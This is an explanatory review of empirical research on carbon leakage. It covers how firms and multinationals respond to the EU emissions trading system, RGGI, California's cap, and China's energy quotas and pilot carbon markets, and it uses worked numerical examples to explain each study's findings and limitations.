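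The same thing can happen within a single firm. A manufacturer might cast metal parts and assemble them into machines. Casting adds $30 of value and emits 80 tonnes, while assembly adds $70 and emits 20 tonnes, so the firm emits 1 tonne per dollar of value added. If it starts buying its castings abroad, it emits 20 tonnes for $70 of value added, or about 0.29 tonnes per dollar. Dividing by the $100 of sales instead gives only 0.2 tonnes per dollar, because sales include the value of the imported castings.

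If a firm buys castings from a domestic supplier instead of making them, the emissions still count toward the national total. If it imports them, the emissions drop out of that total. Cherniwchan and colleagues propose that freer trade leads firms to move the dirty stages of production abroad, which they call the pollution offshoring hypothesis. In 2016 they knew of no study that had tested it directly. A direct test requires records of what individual firms import.

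Changes within industries can also hide a pollution haven effect. Economists have often compared industries' pollution control costs with their imports, expecting more imports in industries with higher costs. But they observe costs only for the firms that remain. Cherniwchan and colleagues credit Arik Levinson and Scott Taylor with first recognising this problem, in 2008.

Suppose pollution control accounts for 10% of costs in the dirtier half of an industry and 2% in the cleaner half, an average of 6%. New rules raise the dirtier half's share to 12%, and four fifths of its production moves abroad. The industry's average then falls to about 3.7%, because most of the remaining production is clean. Imports have risen while measured pollution control costs have fallen, so a simple comparison would suggest that strict rules do not encourage imports, even though the new rules caused the move.

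Emissions accounts can rule out some explanations for a fall in emissions without identifying its cause. If a country's footprint falls along with its territorial emissions, growing imports cannot fully explain the territorial fall. But a falling footprint does not show that a policy caused no leakage. If lower European demand for oil reduces its price and drivers in India burn more, the extra emissions are counted in India's territorial emissions and footprint, not Europe's.

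## Carbon prices in Europe and the United States: what happened to regulated firms and power plants

The European Union's emissions trading system covers more than 12,000 power stations and factories in 31 countries but leaves out many smaller plants. A site that burns fuel must join if its capacity is at least 20 megawatts. A firm with one 25-megawatt site and one 5-megawatt site therefore has to hand in permits, while a firm with two 15-megawatt sites does not, although both have 30 megawatts in total.

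*Does Pricing Carbon Mitigate Climate Change?* (Colmer, Martin and colleagues, 2024) used such differences to compare French manufacturers between 1996 and 2012. Official surveys record the fuel that French plants burn, so the researchers could calculate emissions for both regulated and unregulated firms, starting nine years before the scheme began. They matched 149 regulated firms with the unregulated firms in the same industries that were most similar in size, emissions, energy use and imports in 2000. The two groups' emissions moved closely together until 2005, when the regulated firms' emissions dropped.

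| Change at regulated firms relative to their matches | 2005–2007 | 2008–2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide emissions | −14% | −16% |
| Value added | −5% | +10% |
| Employment | 0% | +5% |
| Buildings and equipment | +8% | +11% |
| Imports | +2% | +5% |

Only the falls in emissions are statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Regulated firms also spent more on cleaner production equipment, such as efficient boilers. The scheme cut French industrial emissions by an estimated 5.4 million tonnes a year.

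### How the French study looked for leakage

Colmer and colleagues found no clear drop in the regulated firms' value added or size. Value added would have fallen if the firms had started buying their dirtiest components instead of making them, and the firms would have shrunk if they had lost customers to unregulated rivals. The firms also did not replace their own fuel with bought electricity, which would have moved emissions to power stations. The researchers counted emissions from all of a firm's French plants, so shifting work between those plants could not explain the fall in emissions.

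The researchers also calculated how much of the fall in emissions per euro of value added imports could explain. At the top of the margin of error, regulated firms' imports rose by 18.6% in the second period. Before the scheme began, firms with 10% more imports tended to emit about 1% less per euro of value added. Even that increase would therefore explain a fall of only 1.8%, about a tenth of the measured fall.

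The evidence on lost business is less precise. In 2005–2007, the margin of error for value added runs from a fall of about 22% to a rise of about 12%, so the study could have missed a substantial loss of trade to rivals. The sample also leaves out any firms that closed and lost their customers to foreign producers, because it includes only firms that appear in every period. This is less of a concern because Colmer and colleagues found that regulated firms were no more likely than others to drop out of the data.

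The estimated emissions cut depends partly on the matching. Requiring much closer matches removed almost half the sample, and no effect remained statistically significant. Similar studies found that the scheme reduced industrial emissions in Norway but not in Germany. Where a carbon price does not cut emissions, finding no leakage is little evidence about whether cuts would cause it.

### Companies with plants inside and outside Europe

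French records do not show what a firm's foreign sister companies emit. *Searching for carbon leaks in multinational companies* (Dechezleprêtre, Gennaioli and colleagues, 2021) looked for leakage to such companies, using a survey by the Carbon Disclosure Project, a non-profit that collects climate data for investors. The survey breaks down each company's emissions by region. The data cover 1,122 companies from 2007 to 2014, 261 of which owned plants in the European scheme.

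The main measure was the share of a company's emissions that occurred in Europe. If a company emits 60 tonnes in Europe and 40 elsewhere, and moves production responsible for 6 tonnes out of Europe, its European share falls from 60% to 54%. If it eliminates those 6 tonnes instead, the share still falls, to about 57%. Large-scale leakage should therefore have lowered the share, although a fall alone would not have proved leakage.

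The researchers found no such fall. In several versions of the comparison, the yearly change in the European share at regulated companies was within half a percentage point of the change at other companies, and the difference was never statistically significant. The result was similar for manufacturers that the European Commission considered most at risk of leakage.

Dechezleprêtre and colleagues calculate that leakage could account for at most about 14% of the regulated companies' European cuts. Their estimates in tonnes are less certain. Relative to other companies, the average regulated company's European emissions fell by about 515,000 tonnes a year, and its emissions elsewhere rose by 107,000. The rise is not distinguishable from zero, but its margin of error extends to about 480,000 tonnes, nearly as much as the European cut. The two calculations probably differ because comparing shares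 gives every company equal weight, while a few very large emitters dominate a comparison in tonnes.

Companies chose whether to answer the survey, and they reported their own emissions. The researchers could check the European answers against the scheme's verified records, which matched fairly well (a correlation of 0.88), but they had no such check for other regions. The data also start two years after the scheme did and cannot be used to measure rivals' emissions.

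Higher permit prices were associated with lower emissions both inside and outside Europe, possibly because companies brought cleaner methods from their European plants to their plants elsewhere. That would be negative leakage.

### Rising emissions in Africa and in imports

Känzig, Marenz and Olbert (2024) reached a different conclusion in *Carbon Leakage to Developing Countries*. They located almost 16,000 African subsidiaries of more than 1,500 multinationals in industries such as manufacturing, mining and oil. Few of these subsidiaries publish their emissions, so the researchers used maps of estimated emissions to track the area around each one from 2010 to 2019.

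France introduced a carbon tax in 2014 and Germany did not. In a simple first comparison, emissions around the African subsidiaries of French companies rose about 2.4% more after the tax than emissions around those of German companies.

For their main analysis, they calculated the carbon price each multinational faced across Europe, accounting for national carbon taxes, the trading scheme and the share of each country's emissions that the two covered. The average price per tonne in 2019 was about €55 in Sweden and €11 in Germany. A company with half its European assets in each country would face about €33, three times the price for a company with assets only in Germany. The researchers fixed asset shares at their 2007–2009 levels so that later moves of assets would not affect the measure.

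An increase of one standard deviation in this price, a typical difference between companies, raised emissions around African subsidiaries by just over 2%. The effect was larger in African countries with weaker environmental rules. Companies facing higher prices also reduced investment and employment in their European home countries, but their worldwide totals did not change significantly, which fits relocation better than a general decline.

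The maps cannot separate a subsidiary's emissions from its neighbours', although the result held for areas of different sizes. The comparison could also be misleading if companies with more assets in countries with high carbon prices were expanding in Africa for reasons unrelated to those prices.

This finding is compatible with the null result for multinationals. If a company emits 60 tonnes in Europe, 2 in Africa and 38 elsewhere, a 2% rise in Africa adds only 0.04 tonnes. Europe's share falls from 60% to 59.98%, a change far too small for Dechezleprêtre and colleagues to have detected. A rise that small may also offset very little of a European cut. Känzig and colleagues show that some emissions probably moved, but not what fraction of the cut moved.

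Trade data allow a broader search for leakage because they include goods made by foreign rivals as well as by a company's own plants. In *Trade Flows, Carbon Leakage, and the EU Emissions Trading System*, Kuusi and Wang (2022) applied a gravity equation like Aichele and Felbermayr's to trade among 60 countries from 2000 to 2018. They estimate that the scheme raised the carbon intensity of the EU's imports by 4% and lowered that of its exports. The 2024 journal version concludes that the carbon embodied in the EU's trade rose moderately overall.

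An earlier study by Naegele and Zaklan used a similar method and found no significant leakage, but it had data for only three years, the last of which was 2011. The longer series may show an effect that was not detectable in the shorter one. As with Kyoto, the fall in the carbon intensity of exports could mean that European factories became cleaner.

### What the pooled results measure

Besides the forecasts, Chen and colleagues pooled studies of what happened after trading schemes began. They discarded 15 of the 38 studies because of a medium or high risk of bias. Each pooled result below combines at most four studies.

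| Outcome | Pooled effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| International trade | 0.03 | −0.03 to 0.09 |
| Emissions moved within firms | 0.04 | −0.02 to 0.10 |
| Investment outside the scheme | 1.07 | 0.54 to 1.59 |
| Coal power outside US regional schemes | 0.05 | 0.00 to 0.09 |
| Other power outside US regional schemes | 0.39 | −0.05 to 0.83 |

The effects on investment and coal power are statistically significant. The intervals for the other three include zero, so those results are consistent with no effect.

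None of these numbers is a leakage rate. The trade figure corresponds to a rise of about 3%, but some of the underlying studies measure the value of goods and others the carbon in them. Even if all of them measured carbon, the leakage rate would depend on the size of the domestic cut. If producing a region's imports emits 100 million tonnes, a 3% rise adds 3 million. The leakage rate is then 10% if the policy cut domestic emissions by 30 million tonnes, and 50% if it cut them by 6 million.

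The figure for movement within firms compares emissions from subsidiaries inside and outside the regulated area. Chen and colleagues found this movement only in China's regional pilot schemes. In Tokyo and neighbouring Saitama prefecture, companies in the schemes reduced emissions at their unregulated sites too.

The investment figure is the largest, but also the least closely tied to pollution. It combines the number of investments with their value, and some of the studies only count subsidiaries. A company that opens a second foreign subsidiary doubles its count, whether the new one is a steelworks or a sales office. The 1.07 is therefore evidence that investment moved, but it does not mean that emissions elsewhere rose by 107% of the cut.

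Studies of individual countries suggest that the companies that moved were not always the heaviest polluters. According to Kuusi and Wang, Koch and Basse Mama found that the scheme's average effect on foreign investment by German multinationals was very small and not statistically significant. A few companies did shift production out of the scheme, but they were not in the energy-intensive industries it targets. In Italy, Borghesi and colleagues found a weak effect on the number of new foreign subsidiaries and a larger one on production at foreign subsidiaries, especially in industries that trade heavily.

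### Power stations in the United States

Electricity can cross a regulatory boundary much more easily than steel or cement. Utilities can replace local power with power from a neighbouring state over existing lines, without anyone building or moving a plant. The Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative has capped emissions from larger power stations in a group of northeastern states since 2009, but utilities there can import power from neighbouring states that have no such cap.

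*Leakage in regional environmental policy* (Fell and Maniloff, 2018) used detailed data on generation and transmission to show that the scheme reduced coal-fired generation in the capped states and increased output from efficient gas plants in surrounding states, even though complying with the cap cost little. An earlier conference paper, *Beneficial Leakage* (Maniloff and Fell, 2015), traced the replacement power to Pennsylvania and Ohio and separated the scheme's effect from that of cheap gas.

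A larger share of generation than of emissions moved outside the capped states, because gas plants emit much less than coal plants. Suppose a coal plant emits 1 tonne of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour and an efficient gas plant emits 0.4. If the capped states generate 100 megawatt-hours less from coal and their neighbours replace all of it with gas, emissions fall by 100 tonnes inside the boundary and rise by 40 outside. All 100 megawatt-hours have moved, but the leakage rate is 40% and total emissions fall by 60 tonnes.

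RGGI's own figures are consistent with some generation moving outside the ten capped states. Between 2006–2008 and 2009–2011, average annual demand for electricity in those states fell by 16.1 million megawatt-hours, while generation there fell by 19.4 million. Power from outside must have covered the difference of 3.3 million. But this comparison doesn't isolate the cap's effect, because fuel prices and the economy were also changing.

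New York's grid operator found no statistically significant leakage in its models of the scheme and judged that permit prices had been too low to cause any, according to Power Magazine. Fell and Maniloff's results suggest that even a low price can cause leakage when replacement power is readily available. Chen and colleagues note that most authors found some increase in coal power outside the capped area, which would have offset part of the gain from gas.

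California had a worse result. Lo Prete, Tyagi and Hohl (2018) estimated that its trading scheme reduced output from efficient gas plants in the state and increased coal-fired generation elsewhere in the western United States. They put the leakage rate at about 70%, above the 45% that Caron and colleagues had forecast. The leakage rate can be high even when little production moves, if the replacement power is dirtier. With the emission rates in the example above, cutting 100 megawatt-hours of gas power saves 40 tonnes, but replacing 28 of those megawatt-hours with coal power adds 28 tonnes, which is 70% of the saving.

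### Why measured leakage from manufacturing is small

Free allocation is the most common explanation. European manufacturers received most of their permits free during the years that Colmer and colleagues studied, and Dechezleprêtre and colleagues suggest that this may have prevented leakage. But until 2012, governments allocated most free permits according to past emissions, which gave firms little reason to maintain production. From 2013, governments also considered past production and how efficient each industry could be.

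There is little direct evidence that free permits kept production in Europe. Kuusi and Wang found only one study of the question. In it, Ulmer compared industries that narrowly qualified for free permits with industries that had to buy them, and found that free permits had no great effect on trade. If that result is right, production stayed in Europe for some other reason.

Low prices are a plausible explanation. The permit price briefly exceeded €30 in the scheme's first phase, fell almost to zero by the end of 2007, and spent most of 2009–2012 between €8 and €15. If making a tonne of a product releases 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide, a permit price of €10 adds €20 to its cost, which may be less than the cost of shipping a replacement from another continent. In Chen and colleagues' review, recessions, demand and electricity prices often influenced trade more than carbon prices did.

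Low carbon prices do not always prevent leakage. Investment moved away from China's pilot schemes within about three years, although permits cost an average of only $5 per tonne. Chen and colleagues suggest that less efficient economies may respond more strongly to a carbon price. Differences between schemes make it hard to identify a price below which leakage does not occur.

Relocation is also expensive, and many firms had a cheaper alternative. French managers told researchers that an energy-saving investment typically had to pay for itself within three years. For example, a new boiler that costs €400,000 and saves €100,000 of fuel a year would take four years to pay for itself, so the firm would not buy it. If a carbon price added €40,000 to the yearly saving, the boiler would pay for itself in just under three years, and the firm would buy it. Colmer and colleagues argue that investments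 of this kind explain how firms cut emissions without shrinking. Koch and Basse Mama found that the German firms that moved had relatively little capital, which also fits this explanation.

The periods studied may have been too short to detect investment leakage. The French data end eight years after the scheme began, but a steelworks or cement kiln can operate for decades. In a survey of about 800 manufacturers in six European countries, regulated firms were more likely than others to say that future carbon prices could lead them to downsize in Europe. These answers are weak evidence of what firms will do, partly because firms that warn of leaving may receive more free permits.

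### Whether the results hold at higher prices

Kuusi and Wang report that the permit price was about €3 in 2013 and about €80 in January 2022. At €80, the product in the earlier example would cost an extra €160 per tonne instead of €20. Neither of the two main null results covers permit prices much above €30. Känzig and colleagues found leakage, and their data include companies that faced higher carbon prices, since Sweden's carbon tax was €112 in 2019.

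The effect of a carbon price may not grow in proportion to the price. In Colmer and colleagues' model, firms switch to cleaner equipment only within a middle range of carbon prices. Below that range switching is unprofitable, and above it firms produce less instead. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues' model has a similar turning point. As the price rises, multinationals first invest in cleaner methods that also reduce their emissions abroad, but at still higher prices they produce less in Europe and have less reason to invest in them.

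Neither team measured where that turning point lies. Their findings are good evidence that a modest carbon price, combined with free permits, did not drive large amounts of manufacturing out of Europe before 2015. They are much weaker evidence about the effects of prices several times higher, especially as the EU replaces free permits with a charge on imports.

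## Production moved between plants of the same company

China's Top 1,000 programme, announced in April 2006, limited how much energy the country's biggest industrial users could consume, whereas companies in the European trading scheme could emit as much as they liked if they bought enough permits. The programme covered the 1,008 firms in nine energy-intensive industries that had each used more than 180,000 tonnes of coal equivalent (the energy in that much coal) in 2004. Together they accounted for 47% of China's industrial energy use.

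Many of these firms belonged to conglomerates, groups of companies under common ownership, but the programme left out their smaller sister companies. In *Regulating Conglomerates*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) used company registration records to find these sister companies and see whether they took over production.

The government wanted firms to use energy more efficiently and hoped to save 100 million tonnes of coal equivalent by 2011. Efficiency was hard to monitor, so local officials used a quota on each firm's total energy use as a proxy. A firm could meet its quota by becoming more efficient, producing less, or shifting production to an affiliate.

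Enforcement was strict. Outside auditors checked the firms every year, and provincial leaders' own evaluations depended on meeting the targets. Firms could not shrink in advance to stay off the list, because the government chose them based on their energy use from two years earlier.

### What the regulated firms did

Chen, Chen and colleagues compared the regulated firms with large energy users that came under regulation only in 2012, excluding any that belonged to the same conglomerates. The two groups had followed similar trends before the programme began. Afterwards, energy use at the regulated firms fell by about 16% relative to the others, and output, measured by revenue, fell by about 20%.

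The regulated firms therefore saved energy by producing less. Both they and the comparison firms became more efficient over these years. The margin of error rules out an extra gain of more than 4% for the regulated firms, whereas the government had aimed for 20%.

Five years may have been too short for firms to do anything other than move production. These industries ran mainly on coal, which was cheap, and using much less of it would have required expensive new machinery. One regulated firm began replacing its equipment in 2007 but became more efficient only in 2011, after delays in construction and installation. The French manufacturers that Colmer and colleagues studied had easier options, such as new boilers.

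### Where the output went

The researchers identified 2,466 affiliates in the same narrow industries as the regulated firms, counting only ownership stakes of at least 25%. They matched each affiliate with firms that had no ownership link to a regulated firm but were in the same industry and of similar size. After the programme began, the affiliates' output rose by about 12% relative to their matches. Their energy use rose by about 30%, although that figure covers only the larger affiliates. Their efficiency did not change significantly.

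Affiliates might have grown for other reasons. For example, large conglomerates could have come through the 2008 financial crisis better than independent firms. To check, the researchers ran a placebo test, which looks for an effect where the proposed cause should not produce one. They examined affiliates that were in the same broad industry as the regulated firms but made different products. A cement company's glassworks, for example, belongs to the same conglomerate but cannot replace lost cement output. Output at such affiliates did not change, so belonging to a large conglomerate does not by itself explain the growth.

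The affiliates were too small to replace all the lost output. A regulated firm had on average 2.45 affiliates in its industry, each about 19.3% of its size, so if the firm made 1,000 units, its affiliates together made about 473. In the estimates with the fullest set of controls, the affiliates' output rose by 12.7%, or 60 units in this example, while the regulated firm's output fell by 14.5%, or 145 units. The conglomerate thus recovered about 41% of the lost output.

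Competitors took over some of the remaining production. In industries that the programme covered more heavily, unregulated firms with no link to a regulated one also expanded, by 7–8% on average.

### Correcting the comparisons

That growth distorts both comparisons because both used such competitors as the unregulated group. To correct for it, the researchers built a model in which conglomerates divide production among their plants and customers switch suppliers when prices rise. They fitted the model to data from before the programme, then checked it against the changes they had measured. It reproduced the changes in output well, but not the rise in affiliates' energy use.

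| Change in output according to the model | Firms of interest | Comparison firms | Measured difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulated firms | −14.0% | +6.5% | −20.5% |
| Affiliates | +19.3% | +6.5% | +12.8% |

The competitors' growth makes the regulated firms' losses look larger and the affiliates' gains look smaller. Comparing regulated firms directly with their own affiliates avoids this bias. Chen, Chen and colleagues found that the gap between the two groups widened by 32–37%, close to the 33% the model predicts.

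The model can also track energy use across all the firms in these industries. Its figures imply the following changes for every 100 tonnes of coal equivalent that the industries used before the programme:

| Tonnes of coal equivalent | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulated firms | 56.0 | 44.8 | −11.2 |
| Their affiliates | 30.0 | 36.2 | +6.2 |
| All other firms | 14.0 | 14.9 | +0.9 |
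| Total | 100.0 | 95.9 | −4.1 |

The increases outside the programme's boundary offset 63% of the cut inside it, and most of them were at affiliates. The true rate may be lower, because the model assumes that regulated firms cut their energy use by the full 20% the government wanted, while the measured cut was smaller, at roughly 100 million tonnes a year. The modelled saving across all firms is 48 million tonnes, or about 4%, which would mean that just over half of the measured cut leaked.

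Officials assessed the programme by tracking only the regulated firms' energy use over time, so energy use that moved to an affiliate counted as a saving. They concluded that the programme had worked, and in 2012 the government expanded it to 16,078 firms.

### Whether the programme was still worthwhile

A 4% cut in the energy use of such large industries is still substantial. Chen, Chen and colleagues weigh it against the cost to buyers, because their model predicts that the programme raised prices by about 3.5%. They estimate that the programme improved welfare if avoiding a ton of carbon emissions is worth more than $161, including the health benefits of cleaner air. The threshold ranges from $114 to $199 under other assumptions.

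For comparison, a US government working group valued the climate damage from a ton at $51 in 2021, and the economists Tamma Carleton and Michael Greenstone proposed $125. The researchers estimated the local health benefits in China at $4–$17 per ton. Adding those benefits to the higher climate value gives at most $142, which is below the main threshold but within the range. Leakage therefore raised the programme's cost per unit of energy saved but did not make the programme worthless.

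A cap on each conglomerate's total energy use would remove the reason to shift production between sister firms, though unrelated competitors could still expand. The model suggests that it would save 10% more energy at the same welfare cost, or about 5 million extra tonnes of coal equivalent a year. Conglomerates could cut energy use wherever that costs least, instead of moving work to smaller and less productive plants. In the model, the cap works almost as well as a tax on everyone's energy use. Officials could identify the affiliates from public ownership records, and would need to add far fewer firms than in the 2012 expansion.

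### California's carbon price

Companies can also shift production between their plants in response to a carbon price. California's trading scheme has covered large industrial plants since the start of 2013. *Real Effects of Climate Policy* (Bartram, Hou and Kim, 2021) tracks 2,806 US plants owned by 511 listed companies from 2010 to 2015. It excludes electric utilities, so its results do not reflect the leakage through imported power that Lo Prete and colleagues found.

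The researchers classified companies as financially constrained or unconstrained, using six indicators of how easily they could raise money, such as size and credit ratings. An unconstrained company can keep running every profitable plant, but a constrained one has to choose among them. If permits make its Californian plant less profitable, a constrained company may do better to spend its limited funds on a plant in Nevada, even though the Californian plant still makes money.

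Constrained companies cut emissions at their Californian plants by 33% relative to their plants in other states. They increased emissions at the plants in other states by 29% relative to plants owned by constrained companies with no operations in California. The estimates fall to 28% and 18% after allowing for different trends in each industry. Unconstrained companies did not significantly change their emissions in either place.

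Output moved along with emissions, and emissions per dollar of sales did not change significantly. The researchers found no similar pattern when they repeated the analysis as though Texas or Louisiana had introduced the cap. The 2022 journal version also concludes that constrained companies shifted emissions to similar, underused plants.

The total emissions of constrained companies with plants both in California and elsewhere rose by as much as 21%. If the cap caused all of that increase, leakage within these companies exceeded 100%. But moving production between equally clean plants cannot raise a company's total emissions, so these companies must also have expanded. Bartram and colleagues argue that lower costs in other states made it profitable for the companies to add more production there than they had cut in California. They found that faster economic growth elsewhere could not explain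 the shift between plants, but the rise in total emissions is harder to attribute to the cap. The 21% figure combines a 29-point difference between constrained and unconstrained companies with a statistically insignificant 8% fall at the unconstrained ones.

The relevant sample is also small. Only 70 companies had plants on both sides of the boundary, and roughly half of those were constrained. When the researchers used each of the six indicators separately, the increase in other states was statistically significant for only three, even at the lenient 10% level.

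### Multinationals and China's carbon markets

Ben-David, Jang and colleagues (2018), in *Exporting Pollution*, looked for the same behaviour across national borders. They used the Carbon Disclosure Project survey, as Dechezleprêtre and colleagues did, but covered 1,970 large companies headquartered in 48 countries. They measured the strictness of each country's environmental rules and enforcement using business leaders' ratings from World Economic Forum surveys.

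Companies based in countries with stricter environmental rules emitted less at home and more abroad. Where the rules were one standard deviation stricter, companies emitted 29% less at home and up to 43% more abroad. Their total emissions worldwide were about 14% lower.

These percentages are hard to reconcile. The average company in the sample emitted 1.85 million tonnes a year at home and 1.30 million abroad. A 29% cut at home removes 0.54 million tonnes, and a 43% rise abroad adds 0.56 million, which would leave no worldwide reduction. A few very large emitters may explain the mismatch, as they may in Dechezleprêtre and colleagues' results. The direct estimate for worldwide emissions is the better guide to the total, but the 2021 journal version says only that the companies emit "somewhat less" overall.

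Ben-David and colleagues also asked whether companies move emissions abroad because of strict rules at home or weak rules abroad. Among companies operating in the same foreign country, those whose home governments tightened their rules emitted more there. Changes in the foreign country's own rules had no detectable effect, and relaxing the rules at home did not bring emissions back.

Strictness varies mostly between countries and changes little within each country over time. Companies from strict countries may differ from others in ways the researchers could not measure. When the researchers compared each country only with itself over time, the evidence for higher emissions abroad became weak. The study is therefore weaker evidence about cause than the null result for European multinationals.

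Evidence from China's regional carbon markets is closer to the Top 1,000 findings. *Carbon Leakage within Firm Ownership Networks* (2023) used tax records to follow firms in the pilot schemes and their unregulated sister firms, and found that the sister firms' emissions rose by 8.3%. Once this increase is counted, the schemes' overall effect on emissions is no longer statistically significant. The schemes may still have reduced emissions, but by an amount too small or too variable for the study to detect.

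The leakage occurred mainly where firms received a fixed quantity of permits, which they could keep after moving production to an affiliate.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Management of Carbon Regulatory Pressure*, studied a separate Chinese programme that set emissions targets for cities. They too found that companies cut output without reducing emissions per unit. But they write in one part of the draft that the output moved to other companies' plants, and in another that it moved to the same company's plants in unregulated cities, so the paper adds little to the evidence on shifting production within companies.

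### The conditions for shifting

The best-supported condition for production moving between a company's plants is that the plants are similar. In China, only affiliates in the regulated firm's narrow industry expanded. In California, constrained companies moved emissions to plants in the same industry as their Californian ones, not to plants that supplied them or did unrelated work.

Spare capacity also matters, because a company can use an idle production line at once but may need years to build a new one. Emissions at constrained companies' Californian plants fell by about 46% relative to similar plants elsewhere that had spare capacity, but hardly at all relative to those that didn't. This measure of spare capacity is rough, because Bartram and colleagues treated a plant with many employees per dollar of sales as underused, and some plants need more workers. The Chinese study did not measure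 spare capacity directly, but it found that larger affiliates were better able to expand.

A company that moves production between its own plants can keep the profits, but not every company with this option clearly uses it. The European multinationals also owned plants outside the regulated area and showed no clear sign of shifting production there. This may be because they faced only modest permit prices, while the Chinese firms faced strict quotas. Distance may also have mattered, since constrained companies in California shifted emissions more strongly to nearby states than to distant ones.

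## Outsourced suppliers, sold plants and exported waste

Even without a sister plant, a company can lower its reported pollution by buying its dirtiest input instead of making it, selling a polluting plant to another firm, or sending hazardous waste to a recycler abroad.

Suppose a manufacturer releases 100 tonnes of a pollutant: 40 from making a chemical ingredient, 35 from an old plant and 25 from treating its waste. An outside supplier would release 50 tonnes making the same ingredient, a new owner would run the old plant exactly as before, and a foreign recycler would release 50 tonnes treating the waste.

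| Tonnes released | By the company | By others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Company buys the ingredient | 60 | 50 | 110 |
| Company sells the old plant | 65 | 35 | 100 |
| Company exports the waste | 75 | 50 | 125 |

In every case, the company's own figures improve but the total doesn't fall. If the supplier released only 20 tonnes, buying the ingredient would reduce the total to 80. The company's figures would be the same either way, so researchers need information about the supplier, the buyer or the recycler to tell whether the total fell.

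### Buying dirty inputs

Li and Zhou (2014), in *Offshoring Production or Offshoring Pollution?*, matched US trade records from 1992 to 2009 with the toxic emissions that about 17,800 American plants reported to the Toxics Release Inventory, a public register kept by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and tested whether a plant polluted less when its parent company bought a larger share of its imports from low-wage countries, such as China and India.

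When that share was 10 percentage points higher, the plant's toxic emissions were about 5.8% lower. The journal version, *Offshoring Pollution while Offshoring Production?* (2017), gives a range of 4–6%. The researchers compared each plant with itself over time and accounted for its output, its investment and its parent's total imports.

Companies that bought a larger share of their imports from low-wage countries also imported dirtier kinds of goods. A 10-point increase in that share was associated with imports that were about 7% more polluting per dollar. But Li and Zhou had no data on the foreign factories, so they assumed that each product caused as much pollution abroad as it would in the United States.

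American plants also spent less on pollution control when their parent companies imported more from these countries. If new filters and scrubbers had caused the fall in emissions, spending would probably have risen. This evidence is weaker than the main result because the spending data had gaps, so the researchers had to compare different plants in the same industry.

Most of the suppliers were independent. Imports from affiliates in low-wage countries made up less than 1% of a typical company's imports, so a study of only a company's own foreign plants would have missed most of this trade. Berry, Kaul and Lee point out that such a study can also exaggerate the pollution haven effect, because companies sometimes build plants in countries with weak rules to serve customers there. In *Follow the smoke* (2021), they looked at American imports from 77 countries instead and found that countries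 with stricter environmental standards supplied a smaller share.

Li and Zhou's estimate implies that outsourcing explains only a small part of the American clean-up. The share of imports from low-wage countries rose by 16 percentage points over the period, which would lower a plant's emissions by about 9%. Toxic emissions fell by about two thirds, so these imports account for about 14% of the drop. Levinson (2009), in *Technology, International Trade, and Pollution from US Manufacturing*, had already concluded from industry data that moving dirty industries overseas played at most a minor role.

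### Why imports do not prove evasion

A company may buy from China because wages are lower there, and reduce its own pollution only as a side effect. Zhou's article for The Conversation, *When some US firms move production overseas, they also offshore their pollution*, lists printing, clothing, furniture, and rubber and plastics among the industries where imports from low-wage countries grew most. Labour costs are an obvious motive in clothing and furniture.

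Some of Li and Zhou's results do suggest an environmental motive. The link between imports and lower emissions was about twice as strong in the 100 most polluted American counties, where companies can face more public pressure to clean up. But plants in those counties may also have had more polluting work to outsource.

In *Trade Policy Uncertainty, Offshoring, and the Environment*, Choi, Hyun and colleagues (2023) studied how American plants responded after the United States gave China permanent normal trade relations in the early 2000s. This change, which individual companies did not control, reduced uncertainty about future trade policy. American plants then cut their toxic emissions, mainly by polluting less per unit of output rather than by closing or shrinking. The cuts were larger at plants with foreign suppliers and at those under stricter environmental rules. Heavy polluters were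 especially likely to start buying from abroad or to open subsidiaries in China.

This is better evidence that trade caused the fall in emissions. Because the change was in trade policy, the evidence supports the pollution haven hypothesis but does not show that tightening environmental rules would have the same result.

French data cast more doubt on evasion. In *Imported carbon emissions*, Dussaux, Vona and Dechezleprêtre (2023) studied about 5,000 manufacturers from 1997 to 2014 and estimated the carbon embodied in each firm's imports. To separate the effect of importing from a firm's other decisions, they used changes in world exports of the products it already bought. For example, if world exports of metal castings rose sharply, a French firm that had long imported castings had a reason to buy more, regardless of its plans for its own emissions.

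A 10% increase in imported emissions reduced a firm's own emissions per euro of sales by about 4%, but had no clear effect on its total emissions. The researchers suggest that this is because the firms expanded. A firm emitting 100 tonnes would emit 96 if its sales stayed the same, but would be back at 100 if they grew by about 4%. Its emissions per euro would have fallen even though its own total had not and its suppliers' emissions had risen.

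In their 2020 working paper, Dussaux and colleagues tested whether firms were trying to escape French environmental policy. If firms were doing this, carbon-heavy imports should have had a larger effect than other imports, but the two effects were similar. Imports from other OECD countries, most of them rich, had a larger effect than imports from the rest of the world, where rules tend to be weaker. Large exporters also improved about twice as much as other firms, which suggests that trade itself made firms more efficient.

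The researchers also used energy prices as a stand-in for the strictness of climate policy. Firms facing higher prices did not clearly import more emissions. Their imported emissions rose relative to their domestic ones, but that can happen just because a firm burns less fuel at home. Dussaux and colleagues conclude that avoiding climate policy was not the main motive, though it may have been a minor one.

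Evidence from Sweden is mixed. Duodu, in *Carbon Offshoring and Manufacturing Clean-up*, found that a 10% increase in the carbon embodied in a manufacturer's imported inputs made its production about 5% cleaner but raised its transport emissions by 2%. The improvement was slightly greater when the imports came from countries with weaker environmental policies, as one would expect if firms were evading regulation. But firms in the European emissions trading scheme, which had the most direct reason to avoid a carbon price, showed no such effect.

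### Customers that dropped regulated suppliers

California provides clearer evidence that climate policy can change whom companies buy from. *Rewiring Supply Chains Through Uncoordinated Climate Policy* (Benincasa, Carradori and colleagues, 2024) compared how the same customer, in the same year, treated similar suppliers, only some of which had large Californian plants under the state's emissions cap. After the cap took effect, customers were 2.3–5.1 percentage points more likely to drop a regulated supplier than an unregulated one. They were also less likely to take on a regulated supplier.

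The result also held for suppliers that operated only in California and for those without financial constraints. Some suppliers may have lost customers because they had moved production to their own plants in other states, as Bartram and colleagues found that financially constrained companies did, but this may explain only some of the losses. Customers were most likely to switch when the input was standardised and easy to replace.

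This happened even though permits cost an average of only about $12.50 per tonne from 2013 to 2017 and the state aimed to give a typical industrial plant free permits for about 85% of its emissions.

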